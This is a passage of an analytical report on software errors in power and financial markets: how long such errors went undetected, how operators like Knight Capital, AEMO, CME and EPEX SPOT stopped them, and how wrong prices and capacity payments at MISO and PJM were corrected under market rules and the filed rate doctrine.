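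| MISO, line-relief error | Autumn 2025 | — | 9 days or more | — | Monitor | 19 hours repriced |
| PJM and MISO, old data file | 31 Aug 2021 | — | — | — | — | $10.07 million over 79 days |
| PJM, relief credit | 2009 | 8 years | — | — | MISO staff | Disputed |
| MISO, capacity requirement | 2017 | 8 years | — | — | — | $280 million in one auction |

### Why believable errors last

A crash raises an alarm in minutes, but when an error looks believable, people have no reason to compare the result with a rule or an independent record. If the chance that someone makes the comparison that would reveal the error on a given day is p, finding it takes an average of 1/p days. At a chance of one in a thousand, that is almost three years.

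Most of the table fits this explanation. The engine failure and the $5,001 price ended within half an hour, while the two faults that lasted eight years were wrong formulas that produced ordinary-looking results. But this reasoning may be circular, because it is easy to call an error believable once you know it lasted.

Obvious errors are not always found sooner than plausible ones. The Australian price of 2022 could have come from a real shortage, yet staff traced it to the software in 40 minutes, helped by having just installed an update. The frozen solar estimate was absurd every night and still lasted almost six days, apparently because nobody was watching it. Routine review can also find a small error quickly. The Texas engine produced a single bad result between correct runs on 12 October 2025, and ERCOT announced the price correction three days later.

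These exceptions suggest that a number's plausibility matters less than whether someone is looking at it and has reason to doubt it. A recent software change is often a good reason for doubt, but it was less helpful at PJM because people expected the redesign to raise prices.

### From repaired software to corrected bills

Fixing the software does not correct bills already issued. ERCOT has two business days to correct real-time prices without its board's approval. Five minutes of wrong prices on 14 October 2025 led to new bills on 17 December, 64 days later, according to ERCOT's *Board-Approved Price Correction* (2025).

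Other cases have taken longer. A software error put a wrong transmission limit into the day-ahead market for 27 June 2025. ERCOT's *Market Price Correction* (2025) estimated the change in charges at $124,386, and ERCOT's *Board-Approved Price Correction* (2025) announced the new bills 103 days after the event. ERCOT (2025) took 137 days to announce new bills for 29 March 2025, when the engine applied a limit it should have ignored. Nodal Exchange's *Final Settlement Price Calculation for March 2025 ERCOT Futures* (2025) warned traders that the March contracts would settle before ERCOT's board could act on the 29 March prices.

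The defect with old plant readings took longest. On 15 May 2025, ERCOT's *Board-Approved Price Correction (defect with suspect telemetry)* (2025) announced new bills for 25 August 2024, 263 days earlier. ERCOT's *Correction to Real-Time Market (RTM) Price Correction* (2025) shows that the operator had needed to revise some of its corrections three weeks before that announcement.

### California's count of failed runs

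CAISO's monthly count of market disruptions covers failures of its hour-ahead, fifteen-minute and five-minute markets. CAISO counted 35 in November 2025 and 8 in December, including three from a software patch. January had 20, seven of which CAISO (2026) attributed to a patch. February also had 20, nine of them on a single day when the operator installed a patch (CAISO, 2026). March had 27, including three from a patch.

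From December to March, patches on four days caused 22 of 75 disruptions, or 29 percent. Patches may have caused more, because CAISO's summaries explain only the worst day of each month. The monthly total jumped to 63 in April, including 24 on one day for which CAISO gave no cause, and fell to 44 in May, according to CAISO (2026).

The three markets together should run 408 times a day, so April's disruptions amounted to about half a percent of runs. Other months have been worse, including one June when CAISO counted 121 disruptions, 39 of them on a single day because of an application problem.

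CAISO's count of disruptions leaves out how long each one lasted and what it cost. It also leaves out runs that finish normally but give a wrong answer, such as false congestion, so CAISO could report no disruptions for a month in which every price was wrong.

### New York's count of corrected prices

NYISO counts the prices it corrects. Johnson (2026), in *Market Operations Report*, gives monthly figures for the real-time market, which add up as follows.

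| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals corrected | 22 | 50 |
| Share of all intervals | 0.02% | 0.05% |
| Hours reserved for review | 167 | 263 |
| Hours with corrections | 10 | 18 |
| Average time to correction, in business days | 2.63 | 3.00 |

The number of corrected intervals more than doubled to 50 in 2025, but 31 of them fell in July and September, so a few incidents could explain most of the increase. Staff reserved about 15 hours for review for every hour they corrected, so most suspicious prices turned out to be right. The figures contain at least one mistake, because they show seven corrected intervals but no hours with corrections for August 2024.

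New York's three-day average normally excludes faults discovered after the correction deadline, because these go uncorrected, so it doesn't show how long New York takes to find its faults overall. The statistics also omit day-ahead prices, the size of each correction, and errors that nobody noticed.

The two operators' rates are not comparable because California's measures how often the software fails to finish, while New York's measures how often staff find a wrong price in time to change it.

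### Why recent faults look short

The table includes only faults that someone has found, so a recent fault appears in it only if it was found quickly. For example, a table compiled in October 2026 cannot include a fault that began in October 2025 and takes more than a year to find. The MISO capacity error would have been missing from any such table compiled between 2017 and 2024.

Suppose ten faults begin in January 2025, and staff find five after one day and the other five after eight years. A table compiled in October 2026 would include only the first five, so it would show an average detection time of one day, although the average for all ten is about four years. Short detection times for recent faults are therefore not evidence that operators have become faster.

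Publication rules also limit which errors enter the record. If ERCOT misses its two-day window, it can ask its board for a correction only if the error changes at least one party's charges by 2 percent and more than $20,000, or by 20 percent and more than $2,000. For the error of 14 October 2025, ERCOT found that 18 parties met the first test and three met the second. An error that cost 500 parties $1,900 each, or $950,000 in total, would meet neither test.

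Texas accounts for six of the 14 rows. Its grid operator, ERCOT, publishes detailed notices about individual errors, which makes its faults easier to document, so the higher count does not mean that its software is worse than other operators'.

### Estimating how many faults remain unfound

If two parties look for faults separately, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations by marking the animals from one catch and counting how many turn up in the next. Software engineers use it to estimate how many defects remain after several people have inspected the same code.

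Suppose an operator finds 10 faults in a year and an independent monitor finds 12, of which 4 are on both lists. The operator has found 4 of the monitor's 12 faults, or one third. If it also found one third of all faults, its 10 imply a total of 30:

estimated total = 10 × 12 / 4 = 30

Together the two have found 18 different faults (10 + 12 − 4), so an estimated 12 remain unfound. Because the numbers are so small, chance can change the estimate a lot. An overlap of 3 would give a total of 40, and an overlap of 5 would give 24.

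The estimate is too low if both parties tend to find the same easy faults. Suppose a market has 20 easy faults and 100 hard ones, and each party finds half of the easy faults and a tenth of the hard ones. Each list has 20 faults, 10 easy and 10 hard. If the searches are otherwise independent, about 5 easy faults and 1 hard one will be on both lists. The formula gives 20 × 20 / 6, or about 67, when the true number is 120. Faults that neither party could ever find don't affect the calculation.

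The estimate is also too low if the monitor tells the operator about faults, because this increases the overlap between their lists. If the operator repairs a fault before the monitor can find it, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high. Code inspections largely avoid both problems because reviewers can work separately on the same unchanged version. In a live market, the operator could get closer to those conditions by giving the monitor saved copies of past inputs and results, and by comparing lists only after both have finished.

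## How is a faulty system stopped, and what runs in its place?

Once staff know about a fault, they have to prevent further wrong results. A trading firm can usually disconnect its program, because the market carries on without it. But if a grid operator switches off its dispatch engine, something else has to take over within minutes, because demand keeps changing and power stations still need instructions.

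### Five ways to stop a system

Just before each order leaves the firm or enters the exchange, software checks it against fixed size and price limits and automatically rejects it if it is too large or too far from the current price. In the United States, the SEC's market access rule of 2010 requires brokers to have such limits. It also requires a cap on the total credit or capital that a broker and each of its customers can commit, so a long series of small, normal-looking orders should eventually hit a limit too.

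A kill switch cancels all open orders from a program or firm and blocks new ones. A person can press it, or a threshold such as a maximum loss can trigger it. The firm that owns the program, the broker that connects it to the market and the exchange can each have one. The broker's and the exchange's switches matter most when the firm has not noticed the problem. A kill switch does not reverse trades or close the positions they created.

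A circuit breaker stops trading for everyone, in one security or in the whole market. The exchange's software sets a band around a reference price and pauses trading if quotes stay at the edge of the band for a set time. The exchange then collects orders and reopens with an auction. US exchanges also pause all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent, unless the fall comes late in the day. Circuit breakers react to price moves, whatever their cause. They give people time to look for a fault but do not remove it.

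The operator or its regulator can also suspend the market, usually because they judge that it cannot produce usable results. On an exchange, trading stops until further notice. In an electricity market, the operator continues to tell plants how much to produce, but the auction no longer sets the price.

Software rollback replaces the faulty program with an earlier version while the market keeps running. Engineers usually do this because they suspect a recent change caused the fault. Rollback can end the fault completely, but it can also make it worse, as it did at Knight Capital.

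### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US broker, handled about 10 percent of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 its software made billions of dollars' worth of unintended share trades, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

The faulty program was an order router. It received "parent" orders from another part of Knight's system and sent one or more smaller "child" orders to exchanges to fill each one. An old function in the router, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped sending child orders once the parent was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would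 keep sending child orders indefinitely if activated.

In 2012 Knight wrote new router code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The code was supposed to replace an existing router function called Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, a marker on an order that determines which function the router uses. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no procedure for a second person to check. On that server, the flag still activated Power Peg.

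Starting at about 8:01 a.m., before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When trading began, the eighth server sent out child orders without stopping. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that temporarily held unmatched trades, but they could not quickly tell where the position came from because the account collected positions from several sources. Technicians looked for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market.

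Knight then returned to the previous version, a common response to a bad release, by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. This spread the fault to those servers, because the old code still contained Power Peg and the orders arriving that morning carried the flag that activated it. The old code had done no harm for years because Knight had stopped using the flag.

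In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, involving 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold short $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. Its trading also distorted the market. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half of the volume.

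Knight had limits, but none stopped the faulty orders. One required an order's price to be within 9.5 percent of the best price in the market. It did not limit the number of orders, and it did not apply to orders received before the opening for the opening auction, which included all 212. The account that held the unwanted positions had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. The positions grew by about $2.5 million per second on average, so an automatic stop at that limit could have acted almost at once. The main monitoring screen did not show the limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when volume was high.

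The SEC also found that Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### Should a kill switch act without a person?

After Knight's loss, a former high-frequency trader named Lauer campaigned for automatic monitoring of trading faults. In WatersTechnology's *Should Kill Switches be Fully Automated?*, he argues that such systems are too complex for humans to monitor and that computers have to do it. Knight's case supports him on speed. Senior staff were watching the positions at the opening, but the router was making about 1,500 trades per second, so a person who took one minute to decide to stop it would have let through about 90,000 more.

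The main objection to an automatic switch is that it will sometimes stop a healthy program. Suppose a firm has one runaway program every five years, or about 1,250 trading days, and its switch trips by mistake on 1 percent of days. It will have about 12 false stops for every real one. The switch is worth having when L > f × C, where L is the loss it prevents in a real fault, f is the number of false stops per real fault, and C is the cost of a false stop. If a false stop costs $1 million, the switch has to prevent a loss of more than about $12 million in each real fault. It easily would for a fault like Knight's, but it might not for a small trading desk.

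False stops can be expensive because they can leave a firm exposed to price changes it meant to hedge. Traders often hold two positions that offset each other, such as shares and a futures contract to sell the same shares later at a fixed price. If the switch stops the program after it has bought $100 million of shares but before it has sold the futures, a 2 percent fall in the share price costs the firm $2 million. A stop also removes the firm's quotes from the market. Large losses and high volumes are most common in turbulent markets, so many firms' switches could trip at the same time, when other traders most need someone to trade with.

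How often this happens depends on the trigger. Either a faulty program or a bad day can trigger a loss limit. Comparing the router's output with its input is much more precise and would cause few false alarms, because a correct router never buys more than 1,000 shares to fill an order for 1,000. The SEC criticised Knight for lacking a comparison of this kind.

It is therefore probably best to automate the stop for clear violations and give a person a short deadline to decide on ambiguous ones. To reduce stranded positions, firms can set the switch to block only orders that would increase a position. This requires an accurate, up-to-date record of positions, which Knight's delayed screen could not provide.

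One of Knight's trading groups already had automatic stops for certain strategies, triggered by loss limits. In October 2011 another desk lost nearly $7.5 million after it accidentally used test data to produce live quotes. Knight then made that desk's system stop quoting after a trade, but it did not review whether its other systems needed similar protection.

### The Australian fault of August 2022

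The faulty update in Australia, described earlier, caused the operator's dispatch engine to replace parts of some formulas with default values. AEMO's *Scheduling Error Report* (2022) explains how the update passed its tests and why staff took 40 minutes to suspect it.

In early 2022 the engine failed to solve a case that AEMO was running offline for the energy regulator. AEMO concluded that the same could happen in live dispatch and wrote the update, which it classed as "non-functional" because it was meant to affect only speed.

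An independent certifier checked the software using test cases chosen by AEMO, but none of them included a limit with several sub-formulas, the kind that the defect affected. AEMO's other tests concentrated on solution time. The engine also ran in a simulated live environment from March, again mainly to check its speed.

The "non-functional" label also meant that AEMO did not announce the installation widely to its own staff. When strange results appeared, the people operating the market did not know that the engine had just changed.

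| Time on 10 August 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:30 | AEMO installs the update |
| 11:35 | First affected five-minute interval |
| About 12:10 | Staff identify the update as the probable cause and begin to reverse it |
| 12:35 | The old version is back, and the last affected interval ends |
| 12:40 | First normal interval |
| 13:11 | AEMO first informs the market |

During the fault, the engine bought almost five times the normal amount of four types of reserve. Reserve prices in every region and the electricity price in Tasmania reached or came close to the legal cap. The error directly cut about 1,000 MW of wind and solar output, and some generators then chose to produce less because of the high reserve prices. In total, solar output fell by 1,750 MW and wind by almost 2,000 MW, and hydro and gas plants replaced most of the lost output. The grid was never in danger, but AEMO estimated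 that the extra reserve and energy would have cost about $200 million at the original prices.

Two automatic safeguards did not help. One flags intervals with suspicious inputs, but only when a region's electricity price and the flow between regions both change sharply, so a jump in reserve prices alone does not trigger it. Staff could flag an interval themselves only if the system had already flagged the one before. The other safeguard reruns the calculation with looser limits when the engine cannot satisfy all of them. It produced a price for only seven of the 13 affected intervals. The reruns used the same faulty program, and AEMO eventually recalculated all 13 with the old version.

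AEMO planned to add test cases covering the kinds of limits the fault affected. It also decided to expand its internal notices of software changes, keep key business and IT staff on standby during installations, and tell participants about suspected software incidents before it knows the cause. The internal notices may help most, because if the control room had known about the installation and begun the reversal after ten minutes, the fault would have lasted about 35 minutes instead of 65.

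### When software rollback works

AEMO and Knight both responded to a fault by removing a recent update. AEMO's prices returned to normal, but Knight's losses grew. The difference suggests three conditions for a safe rollback.

Rollback requires an earlier version that is known to work. AEMO had one, because the old engine had worked until 11:30 that morning. When a fault has been in the program for years, there is no sound version to restore. MISO's capacity software had used the wrong hours since 2017, so it needed new code.

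The old version must also be compatible with current data and settings. AEMO's update did not change the inputs, so the old engine could use them immediately. At Knight, the flag's meaning had changed, but the old code still interpreted it the old way. Knight would have had to stop accepting flagged orders, or remove the flag from them, before restoring the old code.

Finally, leftover code should not be able to start running. Knight could have ensured this by deleting Power Peg when it stopped using it. It could also have compared the files on all eight servers automatically after the installation, which would have shown that one was different.

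Operators can test these conditions before a release by installing the new version on a test system, rolling back to the old one and feeding it the orders or data expected on the day. If Knight had done this with flagged orders, it would probably have seen Power Peg run out of control. When staff are unsure whether a rollback is safe, they should disconnect the system before experimenting.

A correct rollback may not restore service immediately. In June 2024, an upgrade disrupted the power exchange EPEX SPOT. Staff deactivated the upgrade, but customers still had trouble connecting. According to EPEX SPOT, the system did not respond normally again until 13:38, three and a half hours after the fault began.

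### What can run while the main system is down

The simplest fallback is to keep using the last good solution. Suppose the engine in the invented town stops after correctly taking 80 MW from outside and 20 MW from plant A. If the plants keep following those instructions and demand rises to 110 MW, fast-responding reserves have to supply the missing 10 MW, which works until they run out. Old results therefore need an expiry time, after which staff have to issue instructions by hand or start another system. The solar estimate that stayed frozen for almost six days in Western Australia had no effective expiry time.

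A standby engine is a second system that receives the same inputs and can take over from the main one. It protects well against broken hardware, but an identical copy will have the same software defects. An operator could keep the previous version on standby for a few days after each update, as long as both versions can read the same data. A separately written engine would protect against more defects but be expensive to build and maintain. With any standby, only one system may issue results at a time, and NYSE failed to meet this condition in January 2023.

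If no engine can produce a reliable price, the operator can use an administered price, which a rule sets in advance, for example as a recent average or a fixed cap. At a price of $60 in the town, plant A would lose $30 on every MWh and have a reason to withdraw, so the operator would have to order it to run and compensate it. A price of $300 would keep both plants running but overcharge buyers.

Australia had this problem in June 2022, two months before the software fault. An administered price cap of $300 per MWh did not cover many plants' costs, so their operators withdrew capacity from the market. AEMO suspended the market across eastern Australia for more than a week and directed plants to run.

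### Europe's separate auctions

European exchanges sell most of the next day's power through Single Day-Ahead Coupling (SDAC), a joint auction they run with grid operators. It sets prices and cross-border flows together. If one exchange cannot deliver its customers' orders in time, the others can continue without it. This is called a partial decoupling, and an incident at EPEX SPOT on 25 June 2024 led to one.

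In SDAC's (2024) timeline, EPEX SPOT began having trouble at 10:08 and informed the auction's coordinator at 11:30. The exchanges postponed the deadline for orders from 12:00 to 12:20, without success. At 13:05 they declared a partial decoupling and reopened the remaining exchanges' order books for 15 minutes so that traders could adjust. The joint auction's final results came at 14:09.

In the area from France to Poland, EPEX SPOT's competitors stayed in the joint auction. EPEX SPOT ran separate auctions and published the results at 15:06, 24 minutes before the deadline for sending delivery schedules to the grid operators.

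In the Nordic and Baltic countries, a different rule keeps all the exchanges together. When EPEX SPOT dropped out of the European auction, its competitor Nord Pool had to leave it there too, although Nord Pool's system was working. The two exchanges then held a regional auction and published a single price for each area at 17:40. They could take this long because the region's deadline was 20:00.

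Capacity on the cables between the two regions had to be sold separately, in a "shadow auction", where traders buy only the right to use a cable and have to arrange the purchase and sale of the power themselves. The office responsible for these auctions first received incomplete and incorrect lists of the affected cables, and it did not have the right list until 13:16. SDAC's table of timings puts the results between 13:27 and 13:59, after the joint auction's order books had closed again at 13:25, but another passage of the same document puts them at about 13:13. Traders used about 15 percent of the capacity they had won from Norway to Germany and none of what they had won from Norway to the Netherlands, perhaps partly because the results came late.

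Waiting longer for EPEX SPOT might have avoided the decoupling. Its system recovered 33 minutes after the markets were decoupled. If the exchanges had then allowed 20 minutes for orders, and the calculation had taken as long as it actually did, they would have had joint results at about 14:42, before the 15:30 deadline. But nobody knew at 13:05 when the system would recover, and a longer delay would have put the auction at risk for every country. MNI reported that EPEX SPOT's council later considered several proposals, including keeping markets coupled for as long as possible.

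The June incident was the sixth partial decoupling in more than 3,700 daily auctions since February 2014. Another, on 24 July 2024, affected the Czech Republic. Procedures used this rarely are hard to carry out well under time pressure, and SDAC credited earlier training sessions with improving communication in June.

### Why CME stayed shut for ten hours

CME Group runs one of the world's largest exchanges for futures and other derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Its main computers are in a data centre near Chicago owned by CyrusOne. On the evening of 27 November 2025, the cooling failed and CME halted its markets. Doherty, Almeida and colleagues (2025) reported in *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* that the temperature inside rose above 38°C.

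CyrusOne attributed the failure to human error. According to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025), staff and contractors had not followed the procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather. CME said the data centre's first attempts at repair made the problem worse and eventually caused several chillers to fail.

CME considered switching to its backup site near New York but decided against it because its information suggested the outage would be short. It then sent customers a series of emails promising a repair in the "near term", Doherty and colleagues reported. CME had announced the halt at 9:41 p.m. Eastern time, and stock futures fully reopened at 8:30 the next morning, according to Finance News Network's *CME resumes trading after data-center cooling failure halts global futures markets*. One of CME's trading platforms stayed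 offline for most of the day.

The halt affected traders well beyond CME. *Chicago data centre outage forced clearers to turn away clients* (Clancy, 2025) reports on its effect on clearing firms, which handle and guarantee their customers' trades. After the restart, some trading firms waited to return until they were sure the problem was over.

Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025) reported that CyrusOne first warned its clients, including CME, of trouble at 4:19 a.m. Central time, more than 16 hours before CME announced the halt. US markets were closed for Thanksgiving for much of that time, so CME might have been able to prepare the move during a quieter period.

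Waiting is reasonable if the repair is likely to take less time than the move, but staff may receive one optimistic forecast after another and never move. A fixed deadline prevents this. Let S be the time needed to open the backup site and R the time the repair would take. Suppose the exchange waits for S and then starts the move if the main site is still down. If R is less than S, the exchange reopens after R, the best possible result. Otherwise, it reopens after at most 2S, when the best possible result would have been S. The outage therefore never lasts more than twice as long as it would have with perfect foresight. For example, if a move takes three hours, an outage of almost eleven hours would be cut to six.

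The rule counts only hours of closure. Moving to another site can also lose orders or leave some firms unable to connect, and firms that paid for fast connections near the main site lose their advantage. An exchange that accounts for these problems might wait somewhat longer before moving, but it can still set the deadline before an outage begins.

CME had two more major outages, on 27 January and 25 February 2026, according to WatersTechnology's *CME’s Duffy addresses outages as exchanges push toward 24/7 trading* (2026). CME Group (2026) announced in October that a new disaster recovery site in Dallas had been open for testing since June, as part of its move to Google's cloud. Trading firms that test their connections there will have fewer problems to fix if CME has to move its markets during an outage.

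## Can wrong prices, trades and allocations be undone?

Stopping a faulty system prevents new errors but leaves the wrong prices, trades or placements it has already produced. An operator can often correct the payments later, but it cannot recover burned fuel or undo decisions people made based on the results. Those who gained from the error also usually want to keep the money. Market rules therefore limit what an operator may change and how long it has to do so.

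### Forms of reversal and their time limits

Repricing replaces published prices with corrected ones. Resettlement recalculates who owes what. It usually follows repricing, but an operator may also have to resettle when a quantity or cost share was wrong. An exchange can cancel a trade, which returns the shares to the seller and the money to the buyer. Compensation leaves the result in place and pays the people it harmed. A full return to an earlier state discards everything that happened after a chosen moment, including valid transactions.

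| Form | Example | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Repricing | New York's real-time electricity prices | Notice by 17:00 the next day, correction within three days after that |
| Resettlement | MISO's "continuing errors" | One year back from the notice |
| Cancelled trade | US shares | Request normally within 30 minutes |
| Compensation | Refunds that FERC orders after a complaint | Normally 15 months, starting no earlier than the complaint |
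| Return to an earlier state | The crypto exchange Paradex | No general rule |

According to Husch Blackwell, the one-year limit is MISO's own reading of its tariff. The 15 months come from section 206 of the Federal Power Act. However, *Appeals court upholds FERC decision ordering refunds from MISO transmission owners* (Howland, 2026) reports a ruling that FERC can order refunds for several years. That case concerned the returns that owners of power lines may earn, so it does not settle how far back FERC can order refunds for auction prices.

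Repricing also requires a correct price to replace the wrong one. NYISO recalculates the price if it can. If the data are missing, its rules allow it to use prices from electrically similar locations, neighbouring intervals or other market runs, such as the day-ahead auction. The result is an estimate, and two competent analysts could arrive at different figures.

A participant who loses money because NYISO missed the deadline usually cannot claim it from the operator. NYISO accepts liability for uncorrected prices only in cases of gross negligence or intentional misconduct. Most US grid operators are non-profit bodies that recover their costs from participants, so if NYISO paid compensation, the market's other users would probably fund it.

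### What a correction costs in the invented town

In the invented town, the software used a line limit of 50 MW instead of 80 MW, and the price rose from $90 to $300. If the operator finds the mistake the next day and reprices the hour to $90, buyers get back $21,000. Plant A produced 40 MWh and now receives $3,600, which just covers its costs. Plant B spent $3,000 to produce 10 MWh on the operator's instructions. It now receives $900, so it loses $2,100.

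If the operator pays plant B the missing $2,100, the accounts look like this.

| | Correct run | Wrong run | Repriced | Repriced, plant B made whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers pay | $9,000 | $30,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Remote plants receive | $1,600 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Plant A receives | $1,800 | $12,000 | $3,600 | $3,600 |
| Plant B receives | $0 | $3,000 | $900 | $3,000 |
| Surplus left with the operator | $5,600 | $14,000 | $3,500 | $1,400 |

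The surplus is $4,200 smaller than in a correct run, which equals the extra production cost caused by the fault. US operators generally pass this surplus on to holders of financial transmission rights, contracts that pay the price difference between two places. At the corrected prices, a contract for 80 MW is worth 80 × ($90 − $20), or $5,600, but the operator has only $1,400. It can either pay the holders $4,200 less or recover that amount by charging the town's buyers another $42 per MWh.

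Correcting bills also doesn't compensate people who reacted to the false price by not trading. Suppose a factory in the town switched off 5 MW of machinery when it saw the $300 price. Power was worth $200 per MWh to the factory, so at the correct price of $90 it would have kept running and gained $550 in the hour. It bought nothing, so it has no bill to correct.

### Cancelled trades on stock exchanges

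US exchanges can cancel a share trade as "clearly erroneous" if its price was far enough from a reference price, usually the price of the previous trade. During regular hours, the threshold is 10 percent for shares priced at $25 or less, 5 percent for those up to $50 and 3 percent above that. The thresholds double outside regular hours. A firm normally has 30 minutes to ask for a review. Since a rule change in 2022, a trade in regular hours generally stands if its price was within the circuit breaker's bands, so these thresholds matter mainly when the bands are missing or wrong.

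The short deadline protects the other side of the trade. Suppose a trader buys 1,000 shares from a faulty program at $34 each and immediately sells them elsewhere at the market price of $40. If the exchange then cancels the purchase, the trader has sold 1,000 shares it does not own. If it has to buy them at $42, it loses $2,000 through no mistake of its own. A long deadline would also let the firm with the faulty program watch how prices moved, keep the mistaken trades that turned out well and ask to cancel the others.

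Knight Capital got little help from these rules in August 2012. Its router had traded 154 stocks, but the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only the six whose prices had moved at least 30 percent from the opening. Knight had to sell or buy back most of the unwanted positions at a loss. This was reasonable for the market, because thousands of other traders had dealt with Knight in good faith at prices that were only slightly off.

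The case for cancelling trades is stronger when the exchange itself is at fault. After NYSE skipped its opening auctions on 24 January 2023, it cancelled thousands of trades in about 250 stocks. Its member firms could also claim compensation for losses that remained, such as those of a trader whose offsetting trade on another exchange still stood.

### The filed rate doctrine

The filed rate doctrine is a further legal limit in US electricity markets. A regulated seller may charge only the rate on file with the regulator and may change that rate only for the future. This gives customers notice of what they will pay and prevents sellers from making private deals or adding charges later. According to Mondaq, the doctrine also covers rules that directly affect a rate.

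Nobody can file a five-minute price in advance, so in an electricity market the filed rate is largely a method for calculating prices. The filed rate doctrine supports correcting a price if the software departed from that method, but not if the method itself produced a price that makes little sense. The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit wrote that the doctrine applies "no matter how compelling the equities". In two recent disputes over capacity auctions, MISO relied on the doctrine to justify changing payments, and power producers in PJM used it to stop a change.

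### MISO's capacity error

MISO's software simulates the grid to estimate how much capacity the auction should buy. Since 2017, it had tested every hour of each day instead of only the peak. A simulated day with enough power at the peak can still have a shortage later, for example after sunset, when there is no solar output. Testing every hour can therefore only add days with a shortage, which raises the amount of capacity MISO appears to need.

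*RTO Insider*'s "MISO Discloses $280M Error, Over-procurement in 2025/26 Capacity Auction" reports MISO's statement that the error had led it to buy more capacity than intended in past auctions, starting with the 2018/19 planning year. MISO adjusted payments only for 2025/26 and left the results of the seven earlier auctions unchanged.

MISO disclosed the error in August 2025, five months after the auction and almost three months into the year it covered. It used corrected shortage estimates to calculate an "appropriate adjustment" for each participant that had bought or sold a net amount of capacity in the auction, but it took no new bids and set no new auction price. Only about 10 percent of participants, by MISO's count, were net buyers or sellers, because most electricity suppliers own enough capacity or buy it beforehand.

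The change was large for those participants. The auction had set a summer price of $666.50 per MW per day in both the north and south of MISO's territory. According to a complaint from power producers reported by Utility Dive, the adjustment cut the effective price by 31 percent in the north, to $459.10, and 56 percent in the south, to $292.20. Over the 92 days of summer, a seller with 100 MW of surplus capacity would lose about $1.9 million in the north and $3.4 million in the south. Summer accounted for roughly 80 percent of the $280 million total. On 18 November MISO announced the last of three summer adjustments, worth $76.8 million.

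Pelican Power, which represents about 3,415 MW in Louisiana and Texas, had complained to FERC four days earlier. The Coalition of Midwest Power Producers, JERA Nex Americas and Rainbow Energy Center filed a similar complaint in December. They argued that MISO was in effect rerunning a finished auction, that the filed rate doctrine forbids this, and that the uncertainty would discourage investment in power plants. MISO replied that the doctrine required the adjustment, "however harsh" the result.

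MISO seems to have the better argument on the legal principle. Its tariff prescribed the daily peak method before the auction and also provided for correcting continuing errors, so sellers had notice of both. The method of correction is easier to attack, because "appropriate adjustment" is vague and MISO had to decide what each party would have earned in an auction that never took place. Some sellers might have offered differently if they had known about the lower requirement.

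Buyers were divided. In Mississippi alone, the state's Municipal Energy Agency opposed Pelican's complaint, while Cooperative Energy, an electricity cooperative, supported it.

The market monitor's objection that the adjustments penalised decisions made in good faith applies to buyers too. Suppose a retailer had bought 100 MW of capacity in advance at $550 per MW per day. When the auction cleared at $666.50, the purchase looked prudent. After the adjustment, a competitor in the north that had waited for the auction pays an effective $459.10, which is $90.90 less than the retailer paid. The retailer receives no credit because it was not short of capacity in the auction. The inflated requirement may also have raised the retailer's contract price, and the adjustment does not change private contracts. If the contract price was unaffected, MISO could answer that the retailer would have been no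 better off had the software been right from the start.

RTO Insider reported that the monitor considered the original prices efficient. One possible reason is that a shortage after sunset harms customers as much as one at the peak. The faulty software may therefore have measured risk better than the rule did, which would be a good argument for changing the tariff.

FERC's list of its MISO orders showed no ruling on either complaint as of 18 June 2026. By then MISO had collected and paid out the money, so a decision in the sellers' favor would require another round of payments to reverse those transfers.

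### PJM's auction for 2024/25

PJM found an error in its capacity auction for 2024/25 before it had finished the auction. The error affected DPL South, a zone in parts of Delaware, Maryland and Virginia. PJM must publish how much capacity each zone needs before bidding starts. For DPL South, it assumed that certain large power plants and solar farms would take part, and it increased the requirement to provide backup for them because it considered them relatively unreliable. They made no offers, so the backup was unnecessary, but it remained in the requirement.

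PJM noticed the problem after bidding closed in December 2022. Keeping the inflated figure would have cost buyers more than $100 million. FERC commissioner Mark Christie estimated that consumers in the zone would have paid $24 a month for the excess capacity, S&P Global reported. PJM asked FERC to let it change its tariff and reduce the requirement, and FERC agreed in February 2023. FERC reasoned that the change was not retroactive because PJM had not finalised the results and no transactions had taken place.

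Power producers that would have earned more from the higher price sued, and in March 2024 the Third Circuit ruled in their favour. The tariff required PJM to calculate the figure, publish it before the auction and then use it. The court held that once PJM had published the figure, a change for that auction was retroactive, even though no final price existed yet.

PJM therefore had to rerun the auction with a number it knew was wrong. It could not find enough capacity to meet the inflated requirement, so the price went to a preset cap. According to the Troutman Energy Report, PJM spent an extra $182.8 million and obtained only 1.9 percent more capacity than in its corrected auction.

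State agencies and customers in the zone complained under section 206 of the Federal Power Act, which lets FERC declare an existing rate unjust and replace it. The Third Circuit's case had concerned section 205, under which a company or operator files its own rates and changes them for the future. FERC rejected the complaint because it believed that any relief would contradict the Third Circuit's decision.

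On 13 January 2026 the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit disagreed. It noted that section 206 expressly allows refunds of money paid while a complaint is pending. Such refunds lower a past rate, so the ban on retroactive changes cannot be absolute. The court called the ban "only a default rule" and the refunds a narrow exception. It also accepted that FERC could use one legal route to reach much the same economic result that it could not reach by another.

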